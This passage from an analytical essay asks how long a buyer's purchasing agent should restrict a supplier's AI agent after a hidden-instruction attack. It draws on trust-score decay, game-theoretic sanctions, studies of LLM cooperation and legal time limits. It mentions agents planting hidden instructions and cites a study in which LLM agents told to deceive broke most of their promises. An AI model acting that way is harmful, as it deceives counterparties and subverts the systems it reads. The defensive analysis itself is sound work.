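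If the buyer learns that the agent has been replaced, it should recalculate the probability of a threat at once. The size of the change depends on who is suspected. Suppose the 90% combined a 60% chance that an intruder had taken over the agent and a 30% chance that the supplier was hostile. A verified clean installation removes any intruder but doesn't change the supplier's intentions, so the new probability is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or about 34%. Waiting 54 days would produce the same drop. The remaining suspicion should then fade more slowly, because a company's intentions take longer to change than its software.

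Evidence of good behavior also becomes outdated when a model is replaced. Two years of clean dealings with the old model are little evidence about an untested new one. A supplier under restriction has reason to announce a new model, while one in good standing has reason not to, so the buyer should require notice of every model change in the contract. However, the buyer should not treat a new cryptographic key as a new agent, because an agent could then shed a bad record by changing keys. Sharif's draft recommends changing keys every 90 days and forbids resetting the trust score when that happens.

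### Decay rates in trust scores for AI agents

Several trust scores proposed for AI agents in 2026 fade with time, but at different rates. Cairn uses a half-life of three days. Ten of the worst possible ratings would lower a new agent's score from 0.5 to 0.18, and nine days without new ratings would bring it back to 0.44. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a half-life of 30 days, so that an agent that was reliable months ago but has since gone quiet drifts back to neutral. That is a reason to let trust fade, but it doesn't explain the choice of 30 days.

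The scores also disagree about where silence should lead. *ReputationChain* (2026) lets them drift to a neutral value, on the ground that decay towards zero would treat inactivity as failure. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), the expected score stays where it was and only the confidence behind it shrinks. Sharif's draft subtracts 10, 20 or 30 points out of 100 after 30, 60 or 90 days without activity, and gives them back when the agent becomes active again. The consequences for a restricted supplier are very different:

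| System | A score of 0.1 after 60 silent days |
|---|---|
| Chard and colleagues | 0.5 |
| *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* | 0.4 |
| *Deliberative Curation* | 0.1, with less confidence |
| Sharif | 0 |

Most of these rules seem designed to stop old trust from lasting too long, and they work less well for old suspicion. Sharif's penalty makes sense for an agent that someone might have hijacked while it was idle, but it also punishes a restricted agent for inactivity that the restriction caused. In *ReputationChain*, a supplier's score drifts to neutral more slowly if it has more verified dealings. This preserves a good supplier's record through a quiet month, but it also means that a long-standing supplier with a low score recovers more slowly than a newcomer with the same score.

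*Deterministic Conflict Resolution* keeps a separate score for each field of work, so an agent trusted in coding starts with a neutral score in medicine. This makes sense for competence but less sense for hostility, because an intruder who hides instructions in a message about delivery dates may well tamper with invoices too.

Few papers give reasons for choosing a particular decay rate. *Deliberative Curation* leaves the choice to each operator, since the best value depends on the agents involved and how often they contribute. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* proposes the general principle that the rate should match how fast things change in the network. A social media post on X loses half its interest within minutes, while a scientific paper takes years. By that principle, the rate for a threat status would depend on how long hostile agents take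 to become benign, but none of these systems bases its rate on a measurement of that time.

Chard and colleagues' simulation of Cairn included agents that gave correct answers at first and wrong ones afterwards. The system detected 95% of them within the simulated period. With Cairn's three-day half-life, each detected agent received little work only until its bad ratings faded. It then returned to use, failed someone again and was flagged again. These repeated returns do little harm in a free search tool, but a buyer that loses €900 a day to a hostile agent would want much slower decay, or a test before the agent returns.

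Whatever rate the buyer chooses, it should store the incident and its date, and recalculate the probability whenever it matters. A note in the purchasing agent's memory calling the supplier "90% likely hostile" would still give that figure in December, when the two-state model puts it at about 6%. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, a score that software had saved did not decay until the next rating arrived. Background checks on people often have a similar fault, because they rely on risk estimates made at the time of conviction. *Providing Another Chance* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating the risk at the time of the check instead. In its North Carolina data, even the people who started with the highest risk came to resemble those with the lowest after enough time without a conviction.

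## How long to withhold cooperation after a breach

A buyer may also impose a sanction, here meaning a restriction that makes a breach unprofitable. Suppose the supplier planted the hidden instructions of 10 May itself, made €20,000 from them and replaced its agent the next day. An inspection shows that the new agent is safe. If the buyer then carries on as before, the supplier keeps the €20,000 and has good reason to try again. The sanction would therefore have to continue after the danger had passed.

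A sanction can also end while the danger remains. If reduced business costs the supplier €20,000 a month, two months are more than enough to cancel its profit, and the buyer could restore normal orders on 11 July. On the more cautious estimate in the previous section, the agent would still be too likely to be hostile until 27 September, so the buyer would keep checking its messages for another eleven weeks. The buyer needs both measures, each with its own end date, because checking messages costs the supplier too little to deter it and withholding orders does not stop hidden instructions.

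### The shortest sanction that deters

Game theorists study such problems with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For the buyer and the supplier, a round might be a month of business. In each round, the two parties decide at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, which here means breaking their agreement. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but it may not over many rounds, because the other party can respond.

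Suppose that after a breach both parties defect for N rounds and then cooperate again. The breach earns the supplier 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2 points. Each round of the sanction then pays it 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. Future losses count for less, partly because the relationship may end before they arrive. The discount factor d measures this: a point in the next round is worth d points now. The breach does not pay if

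2 ≤ 2 × (d + d² + … + d^N)

With d = 0.9, the supplier loses 1.8 points from one round of withheld cooperation, which is too little. It loses 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42 points from two rounds, so two are enough.

The supplier may also hope that nobody notices. If the buyer detects only half of all breaches, a two-round sanction costs the supplier 1.71 points on average, and the buyer needs a third round to bring the cost above 2. The length then rises steeply as detection gets worse:

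| Share of breaches the buyer detects | Shortest sufficient sanction at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| All | 2 rounds |
| Half | 3 rounds |
| A quarter | 6 rounds |
| One in eight | 21 rounds |
| One in ten | None is long enough |

At this discount factor, the supplier loses only 18 points even under a permanent sanction. A buyer that catches fewer than one breach in nine therefore cannot deter the supplier by withholding cooperation for however long. It has to catch more breaches or reduce what the supplier can gain from one.

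The buyer also loses 2 points a round during the sanction, earning 1 instead of 3, so it has an incentive to end the sanction early. A supplier that expects this is less deterred. Writing the sanction's length into the contract helps, especially if software applies it without anyone having to decide again.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

If nobody made mistakes, the buyer could threaten permanent retaliation and never have to carry it out, since the threat would prevent every breach. But agents misread messages and miss deadlines. If each party has a 2% chance of defecting by mistake in any round, the chance of at least one mistake per round is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. Permanent retaliation (grim trigger) then ends cooperation after about 25 rounds on average, or about two years if the parties deal monthly. Two-round sanctions would take up about 7% of rounds, and 21-round sanctions would take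 up 45%.

Tit-for-tat, a more forgiving rule, starts by cooperating and then copies the other party's previous move. One round of retaliation is enough to deter if the breacher goes back to cooperating, because the breacher then earns 0 instead of 3 in that round. But when both parties follow the rule, a single mistake can echo for a long time, as the buyer retaliates, the supplier retaliates against the retaliation, and so on. Generous tit-for-tat occasionally ignores a defection to break this cycle. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses a version that does so 10% of the time, which would end an echo after about nine rounds of retaliation on average.

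The table gives each party's long-run average when both follow the same rule and each makes mistakes 2% of the time.

| Rule | Response to a defection | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Defect in the next round | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Defect in the next round, except for one time in ten | 2.83 |
| Two-round sanction | Both defect for two rounds, then cooperate | 2.84 |
| Permanent retaliation | Defect in every later round | 1.06 |

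A fixed sanction does as well as random forgiveness here, and it is easier to put in a contract.

More mistakes mean more time spent on sanctions under every rule. With a 10% error rate, two-round sanctions take up 28% of play. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested that rate on strategies from four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. In simulated populations, attitudes with higher payoffs spread until only one remained. When all three attitudes started equally common, mistakes made populations less likely to end up cooperative in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and more likely to end up aggressive in all 12.

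A mathematical result also counts against permanent retaliation. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) studied populations in which strategies become more common if they earn more than the average. They looked for strategies that can always repel invaders below some fixed share of the population, whatever mixture of strategies the invaders use, even when players are extremely patient and mistakes extremely rare. They proved that no unforgiving strategy can do this. After a mistake, patient players who never forgive lose a great deal over the rest of the game, while players who forgive earn more.

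The theorem describes whole populations, so a buyer can't use it to decide how long to sanction one supplier. But Dal Bó and Pujals showed that at least one forgiving strategy passes their test. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result (5 or 3 points) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). When both players use it, a mistake leads to one round of mutual defection, and then they cooperate again. With the payoffs used here, a deliberate breacher loses 1.8 points in that round at d = 0.9, slightly less than it gained by breaching, so the buyer would need a version that withholds cooperation for longer.

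*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games*, by Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021), deals with cases that have a deadline, such as an auction in which bidders can revise their offers until it closes. Under its limited retaliation strategies, a party responds to a breach by defecting for a fixed fraction of the time left and then returns to the cooperative plan. If a tender closes on 30 June and the fraction is one third, a breach on 10 May brings 17 days of retaliation and a breach on 24 June brings two. The rule does not carry over directly to monthly orders, because only the final offers count in these games. But with monthly orders, too, retaliation has to be strong enough to deter breaches without making it hard to resume cooperation.

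### When a harsher sanction makes sense

Poor detection is the best reason for a long sanction, as the earlier table shows. Even then, the buyer gains little by making it permanent. At d = 0.9, the first 22 rounds provide 90% of the deterrent effect of a permanent sanction, because the supplier gives so little weight to later rounds.

The formula includes the supplier's gain but not the buyer's loss, so in theory a breach that could ruin the buyer but earns the supplier 2 points needs only two rounds of withheld cooperation. In practice the buyer has to guess the gain, the discount factor and its own rate of detection, and a wrong guess matters more when the loss would be large. If the gain could be as high as 10 points, the buyer needs eight rounds. A buyer that can easily get the same parts elsewhere also loses little by allowing a wide margin.

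Sanctions stop working when a relationship is about to end. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments with the same payoffs in which language models played against classic strategies. The more successful players multiplied. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still cooperated 96% of the time and died out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2% of the time and grew to more than two thirds of the population.

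Permanent retaliation died out too, so this result does not show that harshness works. A 75% chance of ending corresponds to d = 0.25. At that value, even an endless sanction takes only two thirds of a point from a breacher, so no threat of retaliation could have deterred anyone.

A fixed end date creates a similar problem. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, many of them in games they knew would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half the time through round nine, but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds. If the supplier's contract ends on 30 June, the buyer cannot punish a breach on 29 June by withholding July's orders. It could hold back part of the final payment instead.

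### How readily language models forgive

A purchasing agent that decides when to forgive may not follow the buyer's rule. An early experiment suggested that such agents would keep withholding cooperation after a single breach. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperation in round three.

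GPT-4 is now several generations old. The test was also a poor measure of forgiveness, because the program never retaliated, so GPT-4 earned the most points by continuing to defect. It kept defecting when the researchers told it in advance how the program would behave.

Later models vary widely in how often they cooperate after a defection. In one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in 63% of the rounds immediately after the other side had exploited it, GPT-4o mini in 47% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9%. Affonso found much lower rates in newer models. After any defection by the other side, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 4.5% of the time, GPT-5 Nano 1.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%. Affonso classes the Gemini 3 family as grudge-holders. But Affonso's opponents included programs that always defect, and refusing to cooperate with those is sensible. Affonso also tested the leading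 models only once in each combination of game and opponent.

A different experiment gives a much higher figure for one of the same models. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) started two copies of a model just after a round with a preset outcome, let each copy apologise, and then had both choose their next move. When one copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro had defected alone and then apologised, the other cooperated 46% of the time. After mutual defection, both copies of Gemini cooperated almost every time, as did both copies of GPT-5.5.

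Gemini 3.1 Pro forgave 0.4% of defections in one study and 46% in the other. The apology may explain part of the difference, but the payoffs and opponents differed too. Prompt layout can also matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports significant differences in cooperation between ways of formatting a persona. A buyer would have to test its own agent with its own prompts, and repeat the test after each change of model.

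Long records of past dealings can also keep retaliation going. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play four games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many earlier rounds each model could see. Cooperation declined with a longer record in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80. Cooperation recovered substantially when the researchers replaced the record with an equally long record of friendly play, so the record's content, not just its length, caused the decline.

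Ten combinations kept cooperation at 95% or more whatever the length of the record, so the problem is common but not universal. Where it occurs, old messages in the purchasing agent's prompt could prolong a sanction past its end date. Software should notify the agent that the sanction is over, and the buyer should consider keeping those messages out of the prompt.

### Apologies and compensation

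Messages can help two honest parties recover from a mistake. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, played 30 rounds in which 10% of moves were reversed at random. Agents with no special motive returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9% of the time when they could not communicate and 22% when they could. In one game without messages, two agents kept retaliating out of step until both gave up on cooperation. In the corresponding game with messages, one agent said it hoped to cooperate again, and both did so in the next round.

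Agents instructed to deceive also used the same channel to promise cooperation, and they broke 84% of those promises, compared with about 1% for agents without that instruction. The buyer cannot see whether a supplier's agent has been instructed to deceive, so a promise alone should not shorten a sanction.

Compensation is better evidence because the agent offering it accepts a loss. In a second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let an apologising agent take over some of the other side's penalty points. The table covers cases in which only one agent had defected. The first two columns of figures come from the experiment without compensation.

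| Model | Apologiser cooperates next | Other side cooperates next | Both cooperate after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 29 cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 1 of 30 |

The agents chose whether to apologise and pay, so the figures cannot be taken as evidence that payment caused cooperation. For Claude, mutual cooperation was more common without compensation, in 9 of 16 cases. Mistral paid every time, but the other copy of Mistral almost never cooperated afterwards, and the payer defected again in 12 of the 30 cases. Payment is therefore a poor predictor of good behaviour from these models.

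A sanction that ends when the party in breach pays can still make the breach unprofitable, which is a sanction's only purpose. In two of the experiment's three sets of payoffs, defecting against a cooperative partner saved 2 penalty points. When GPT-5.5 paid, it gave up 4.4 points on average. If breaches regularly led to payments of that size, nobody would profit from them. If the buyer catches only half of all breaches, the payment has to be at least twice the gain, so a supplier that made €20,000 from a breach would owe at least €40,000. Once the supplier has paid, the buyer can drop the sanction and keep only the checks that the remaining risk justifies.

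A party that has breached can also regain cooperation by changing its conduct at its own expense. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in a market where two firms earn the most together if each produces 3.75 units. They made the other firm produce 5.625 units in one round and only 2.5 in the next, and called the second move an apology. Gemini raised its own output to 5 in retaliation, then returned to 3.75.

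Under the game's profit formula, the other firm could have gained at most about 3.5 points from the extra output, and it lost at least 6.25 from the cut. Gemini therefore resumed cooperation after the breach had become unprofitable. But the paper describes only one such run, and its sample prompt for a related game included instructions to match cooperation and punish exploitation in the next round, so the model may simply have been following such instructions.

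### Escaping a sanction under a new name

A sanction works only if the buyer recognises the breacher when it comes back. On an open marketplace, an agent may be able to register a new name in seconds and get the default treatment given to strangers. If new names are free, any restricted agent has reason to take one.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modelled a large population whose members meet at random, occasionally make mistakes and can change their names whenever they like. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members for a while. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, because they cannot prove that they are not past offenders using new names.

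In the game above, a newcomer would have to spend two rounds earning 1 point instead of 3, just as a sanctioned party does. Any shorter trial would make it worthwhile to breach, change names and start again. An honest newcomer loses 3.8 points during the trial. An entry fee of about 2.2 points would also make a breach unprofitable, but it would shut out newcomers that cannot afford it. Friedman and Resnick discuss such fees, as well as free names that each person can obtain only once, so that nobody can replace a name that has a bad record.

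The buyer's supplier has a factory, a bank account and a reputation with other customers, so it would lose far more than 2 points by starting again under another name. The buyer can treat a new supplier well from the start if it has checked that a real company owns the agent. The buyer needs dues mainly for agents whose owners it cannot identify.

The buyer must also decide what the sanction applies to. A cryptographic key is too easy to replace. The model version is harder to change, and it strongly affects behaviour. Affonso found that OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6%, while cooperation by Google's small models rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. Such shifts are a reason to reassess the danger, but a sanction on everyone who uses GPT-5 Mini would punish thousands of companies that had done nothing wrong, and the supplier could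 escape it by switching models.

The sanction should instead apply to the operator, the company that runs the agent, because it profits from a breach and can prevent the next one. The operator also controls much of what the model does. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues et al., 2026) found that the strategies of Gemma 3 12B shifted towards tit-for-tat at higher temperatures, a setting that makes a model's output more random. An operator can change that setting without changing the model or the key. If an operator runs hundreds of agents, the buyer can keep dealing with some of them, as long as the operator loses more from the sanction than it gained from the breach.

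If an intruder sent the message of 10 May, the supplier gained nothing, and a sanction can at most encourage better security. It may also discourage suppliers from reporting intrusions. Suppose the buyer notices a quarter of breaches by itself and sanctions each for six rounds. A supplier that finds an intruder in its agent and keeps quiet then loses 2.1 points on average, while one that reports the intruder would lose 3.4 points even if the buyer sanctioned it for only two rounds. The buyer will hear about more intrusions if it promises not to sanction a supplier that reports one promptly and did not profit from it, and limits its response to the checks it needs for its own safety.

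## Time limits on adverse status in law

The buyer can work out one end date from the risk that the supplier's agent is still hostile, and another from what the supplier gained by its breach, but will often have to guess the figures needed for both. Legislatures have the same problem and usually set a fixed period instead, such as seven years for an unpaid debt on a US credit report. They have done this for many kinds of adverse status, meaning a legal position that leaves someone worse off than others. Copying one of these periods may not work for the buyer, because a period that makes sense for a person with a criminal record may not suit a program.

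### Claims that come too late

If the contract forbids the supplier to tamper with the buyer's systems, the message of 10 May automatically exposes the supplier to a lawsuit. The buyer has a fixed time to sue, called a limitation period. England allows six years for most contract claims. Most US states allow four years for contracts to sell goods, under the Uniform Commercial Code. The parties to such a contract can agree to shorten the period to as little as one year, but they can't extend it.

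The US period for goods generally starts at the breach, even if the buyer doesn't know about it. The English six-year period starts later if the supplier deliberately hid its breach. It then runs from when the buyer discovers it or could have done so with reasonable diligence, so the buyer gains no time by leaving its own logs unread. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the US Supreme Court refused to delay the start of the period for a financial regulator seeking penalties for fraud, partly because looking for fraud is the regulator's job. A buyer that scans every incoming message is in a similar position, which is a reason to count a restriction from 10 May even if nobody reads the alert until June.

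A pure discovery rule could leave the supplier exposed forever, so some rules add an outer limit. In England, a claim for negligence that caused hidden damage must start by

deadline = min(n + 15, max(a + 6, k + 3))

Here n is the year of the negligent act, a is the year of the damage, and k is the year the claimant learned of the damage. If the act and the damage both happen in 2026 and the buyer learns of them in 2034, the buyer has until 2037 to sue. If the buyer learns of them in 2040, it has only until 2041.

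Some events pause the limitation period. US lawyers call this tolling. The period may stop running while the claimant is a child, for example, and companies often agree to pause it while they negotiate. Other events restart the period, which is worse for the defendant than a pause. In England, a debtor who pays part of a debt before the period runs out gives the creditor another six years to sue.

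A court will not normally apply a time limit unless the defendant raises it. Some wrongs have no limit. For example, US federal prosecutors can charge a crime punishable by death at any time.

A limitation period sets a deadline for starting a case, but does not shorten a penalty that a court has already imposed. The buyer's equivalent would be a deadline for recording a threat status, so that nobody could restrict the supplier in 2033 over a message the buyer could have investigated in 2026.

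### Orders made before the other side is heard

A US federal court can order a company to stop doing something before the company has heard of the case. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026), sets the conditions. The applicant must swear to specific facts showing that it will suffer irreparable harm before the court can hear the other side. The applicant's lawyer must describe any attempt to give notice and explain why the court should not require notice.

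The resulting temporary restraining order expires after 14 days at most. The limit was ten days until 2009, but courts did not count weekends then, so the change made little difference. A court can extend the order for a similar period if it finds good cause and records its reasons, and the restrained company can agree to a longer extension.

Other provisions help bring the case to a hearing. The court must consider a longer order, called a preliminary injunction, at the earliest possible time, and must lift the temporary one if the applicant does not pursue the matter. The restrained company can ask the court to lift the order on two days' notice. Unless the applicant is the federal government, it must also provide security to cover the company's losses if the order turns out to be wrongful.

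The Supreme Court enforced the time limit on a restraining order in *Granny Goose Foods v. Teamsters* (1974). An employer had obtained the order against a union in May 1970, and a judge had refused the union's request to lift it. When the union went on strike that November, a lower court held it in contempt. The Supreme Court found that the order had expired months before the strike and that the judge's refusal to lift it early had not made it permanent.

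This is a good model for the minutes after a scanner flags a message. The purchasing agent can restrict the supplier's agent at once, record when and why, and tell the supplier. The restriction ends after a set time unless a person at the buyer gives a reason to keep it. The buyer can probably set a limit shorter than 14 days, since the supplier can reply without waiting for a court date.

Security would also be useful. In the earlier example, a needless restriction cost the supplier €80 a day, or €1,120 over 14 days. A buyer that had promised to pay that sum if the alarm proved false would have to consider the supplier's costs as well as its own.

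### Old convictions and old debts

In the UK, most convictions eventually become "spent". After that, according to guidance from South Lakeland District Council, an employer cannot refuse to hire someone because of the conviction unless an exception applies. A 1975 order lists the exceptions, which include work with children. *Rehabilitation Periods*, a UK government guide updated in 2023, gives the periods in force since October of that year:

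| Sentence for an adult | When the conviction becomes spent |
|---|---|
| Fine | 12 months after the conviction |
| Up to one year in prison | 12 months after the sentence ends |
| More than one year and up to four | 4 years after the sentence ends |
| More than four years, for most offences | 7 years after the sentence ends |
| More than four years for certain violent, sexual or terrorism offences, or a life sentence | Never |

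The periods are half as long for people convicted as children. A simple caution, which the police give without a trial, is spent immediately. An order to pay compensation is spent once the offender has paid in full, much as a payment could end the buyer's sanction. But an unpaid fine does not stop a conviction from becoming spent under the *Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974*.

A new conviction usually delays the date an earlier one becomes spent only if the earlier one is still unspent. The guide gives the example of Sandra, whose theft conviction would have become spent in September 2016. A court convicted her of battery in February 2016, and both convictions then remained unspent until May 2017. Ranjit's fraud conviction became spent in August 2016, and a fine in February 2017 did not revive it.

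Court orders such as bans and restraining orders have their own end dates. If the court gives no date, the related conviction becomes spent after two years, but if the order lasts "until further order", the conviction stays unspent while the order is in force. The buyer could use the same default. If an employee records a threat status and forgets the end date, the software can insert one, so a restriction would have no end date only if someone asked for that.

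Politics has had a large influence on the length of these periods. Under the original Act, a prison sentence of more than 30 months could never become spent. Parliament raised that limit to four years in 2014 and removed it for most offences in 2023. The periods depend mainly on the sentence, although the arrest data discussed earlier suggest that the type of offence matters too.

US law places similar limits on credit reports. Under section 1681c, in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a reporting agency must generally leave out unpaid accounts and arrests after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. Arrests and civil judgments can stay on a report longer if the statute of limitations is longer. These limits restrict what the agency may report but do not cancel the debt.

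For an account that goes to a debt collector, the seven years start 180 days after the missed payments began. If a borrower stops paying on 1 March 2026 and never catches up, the entry must be removed in late August 2033. Congress added this starting point in 1996. It prevents a collector from making an old debt look new by buying it or opening a new file. For the same reason, the buyer should count the time from the supplier's message, not from the latest warning about it.

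The law can also delay the start of an adverse status. The large national credit reporting agencies must wait until a year after treatment to report a debt they know is a veteran's medical debt. A bill that recent may be unpaid only because an insurer or a government department has not paid it yet.

The seven- and ten-year limits do not apply to reports for loans or life insurance of $150,000 or more, or for jobs that pay at least $75,000. Congress set those amounts in 1996, and prices have roughly doubled since, so the exemptions now cover many more ordinary mortgages and jobs. If a buyer exempted orders above a fixed value from its own time limits, that exemption would also cover more ordinary orders as prices rose.

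Congress cut the reporting period for bankruptcies from 14 years to ten in 1978 and removed the seven-year limit on reporting convictions in 1998. A conviction that ended in a fine is spent after 12 months in England, while US federal law lets a consumer reporting agency report it for life. People in the two countries are unlikely to differ that much in how quickly they reform.

### Suspension from a platform

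Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online platforms to warn users who frequently post manifestly illegal content and then suspend them "for a reasonable period of time". The Act doesn't set a number of days. Platforms must also stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. This duty would help a supplier if a competitor kept filing false reports about it.

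The platform must judge each case on the number of violations, their share of the user's activity, their seriousness and, where it can tell, the user's intentions. The share matters for busy agents, because five bad messages suggest an occasional fault if the agent sent 10,000 but an attack if it sent only ten. The platform must also explain in its terms what it considers when deciding how long a suspension lasts.

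The user has at least six months to complain to the platform, which must not decide the complaint by software alone. Small companies are generally exempt from these duties. Article 23 contains no rule on when a suspension starts or what renews it, and platforms may set stricter measures for content linked to serious crimes. One platform could therefore suspend a user for a week and another could suspend the same user for a year, and both might call the period reasonable.

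The flexibility has some value, because no single length would suit both a careless reseller and a fraudster. The buyer could publish a range of lengths and state the exact end date in each notice, which would keep the flexibility and still let the supplier plan.

### Civilians who join and leave the fighting

In war, an adverse status may last for only a few hours. Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities" (quoted in Crimes of War's *Art 51*). No court decides beforehand that someone has lost this protection. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that the rule also applies as customary law in wars between states and within them. Anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, so an attacker needs good grounds for believing otherwise.

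The law is hard to apply to a person who repeatedly joins and leaves the fighting, a problem lawyers call the revolving door. For example, a farmer might plant a roadside bomb every Monday night and work in the fields for the rest of the week. On a narrow reading of the law, soldiers may attack the farmer each Monday night but not during the rest of the week.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) addressed the problem in non-binding guidance published in 2009. The guidance counts an act as direct participation if it is likely to cause harm of a certain seriousness, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Preparing for the act and travelling to and from it also count. Once home, the farmer regains protection, even after taking part many times. The ICRC accepted the revolving door as a deliberate part of the law. It argued that a civilian who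 is not fighting poses no military threat at that moment, and that past participation does not reliably predict what someone will do next.

The guidance treats members of organised armed groups differently. A person whose lasting role in such a group is to fight has a "continuous combat function" and can be attacked at any time until that role ends. As the group's regular bomb-layer, the farmer could be attacked even while at home on Tuesday.

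Several military lawyers who had taken part in the ICRC's expert meetings published objections to its guidance in 2010. Bill Boothby argued that "for such time" can cover a whole series of acts, including the pauses between them. Michael Schmitt argued that people who choose to fight should remain targets until they clearly withdraw, and should bear the risk that the other side fails to notice. Kenneth Watkin objected that the guidance favours irregular forces, since it allows attacks at any time on an army's cook but not on an armed group's. Nils Melzer, who wrote the guidance, defended the narrow reading, in part because a wider one would make people targets for what they might do.

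Courts and governments have not settled whether people who fight intermittently regain protection from attack each time they stop. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that someone who fights once and then breaks away regains protection, but that a member of a terrorist organisation who rests briefly between attacks does not. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war rejects such "revolving-door" protection.

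The critics are right that after ten Mondays in a row, an eleventh bomb is quite likely. But soldiers can seldom be sure that the person in the field is the one they saw at night, and nobody can undo a killing. The ICRC's reading applies the strictest time limit only to killing, the most extreme response. Soldiers or police can still arrest the farmer on Tuesday, and a court can try the case.

The buyer can undo extra checks on messages, so the argument for ending them as soon as the hostile act ends is much weaker in its case. If the supplier's agent attacks every Monday, the buyer should keep checking its messages on Tuesday. Schmitt's position is more useful here, although the buyer would first have to tell suppliers what counts as a clear withdrawal.

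### Sanctions lists with no end date

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and groups that it associates with Al-Qaida and ISIL. A committee of the Council's 15 members adds names without a trial. States must freeze the assets of those on the list, stop their travel and block their access to arms. A listing has no end date and lasts until the committee removes the name.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, challenged this system in the European courts. The committee had listed him in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets without disclosing the evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him. The court accepted that advance notice would have defeated the freeze's purpose, since a person who is warned can move the money, but held that the EU should have given its reasons afterwards and allowed a proper challenge. It left the freeze in place for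 up to three months so that the EU could correct the fault.

The EU sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept the freeze. A lower EU court annulled it again in 2010 and doubted whether a measure that had lasted almost ten years was still a temporary precaution. The Court of Justice upheld that result in July 2013. It required judges to check that at least one stated reason has enough factual support, and it placed the burden of providing that support on the EU authorities. The UN committee had already taken Kadi off its list in October 2012.

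The Kadi judgments required a hearing soon after the freeze and made the authorities prove their case, but they did not limit how long a listing can last. These protections may have mattered more to Kadi than a time limit would have. Under a ten-year limit, for example, his assets would have stayed frozen for nearly as long as they did.

The Security Council had meanwhile created the Office of the Ombudsperson in 2009 in response to complaints about unfair procedure, according to the Charity & Security Network. A listed person can now petition the office. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments for several months, talks to the petitioner, and reports to the committee on whether the listing still has a reasonable and credible basis.

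Until 2011, removing a name from the list required the agreement of all 15 committee members, so a single government could keep someone on it. Now, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. According to the United Nations, the committee had never overturned a recommendation as of May 2024.

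The *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) and an Ombudsperson's report from 2018 give these results:

| Period | Petitions decided | Name removed | Name kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to August 2018 | 74 | 57 | 17 | 77% |
| August 2018 to September 2024 | 28 | 14 | 14 | 50% |
| Total | 102 | 71 | 31 | 70% |

The people with the strongest cases may have applied early, which would explain the fall. For the same reason, the total does not show that 70% of everyone on the list should be removed. A removal also does not prove that the original listing was wrong, since the Ombudsperson considers the position at the time of the petition. Still, the listings of these 71 petitioners had no end date.

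The committee's own reviews seem to remove fewer names. By mid-2010 it had reviewed 488 entries, which then included the Taliban, and removed 45.

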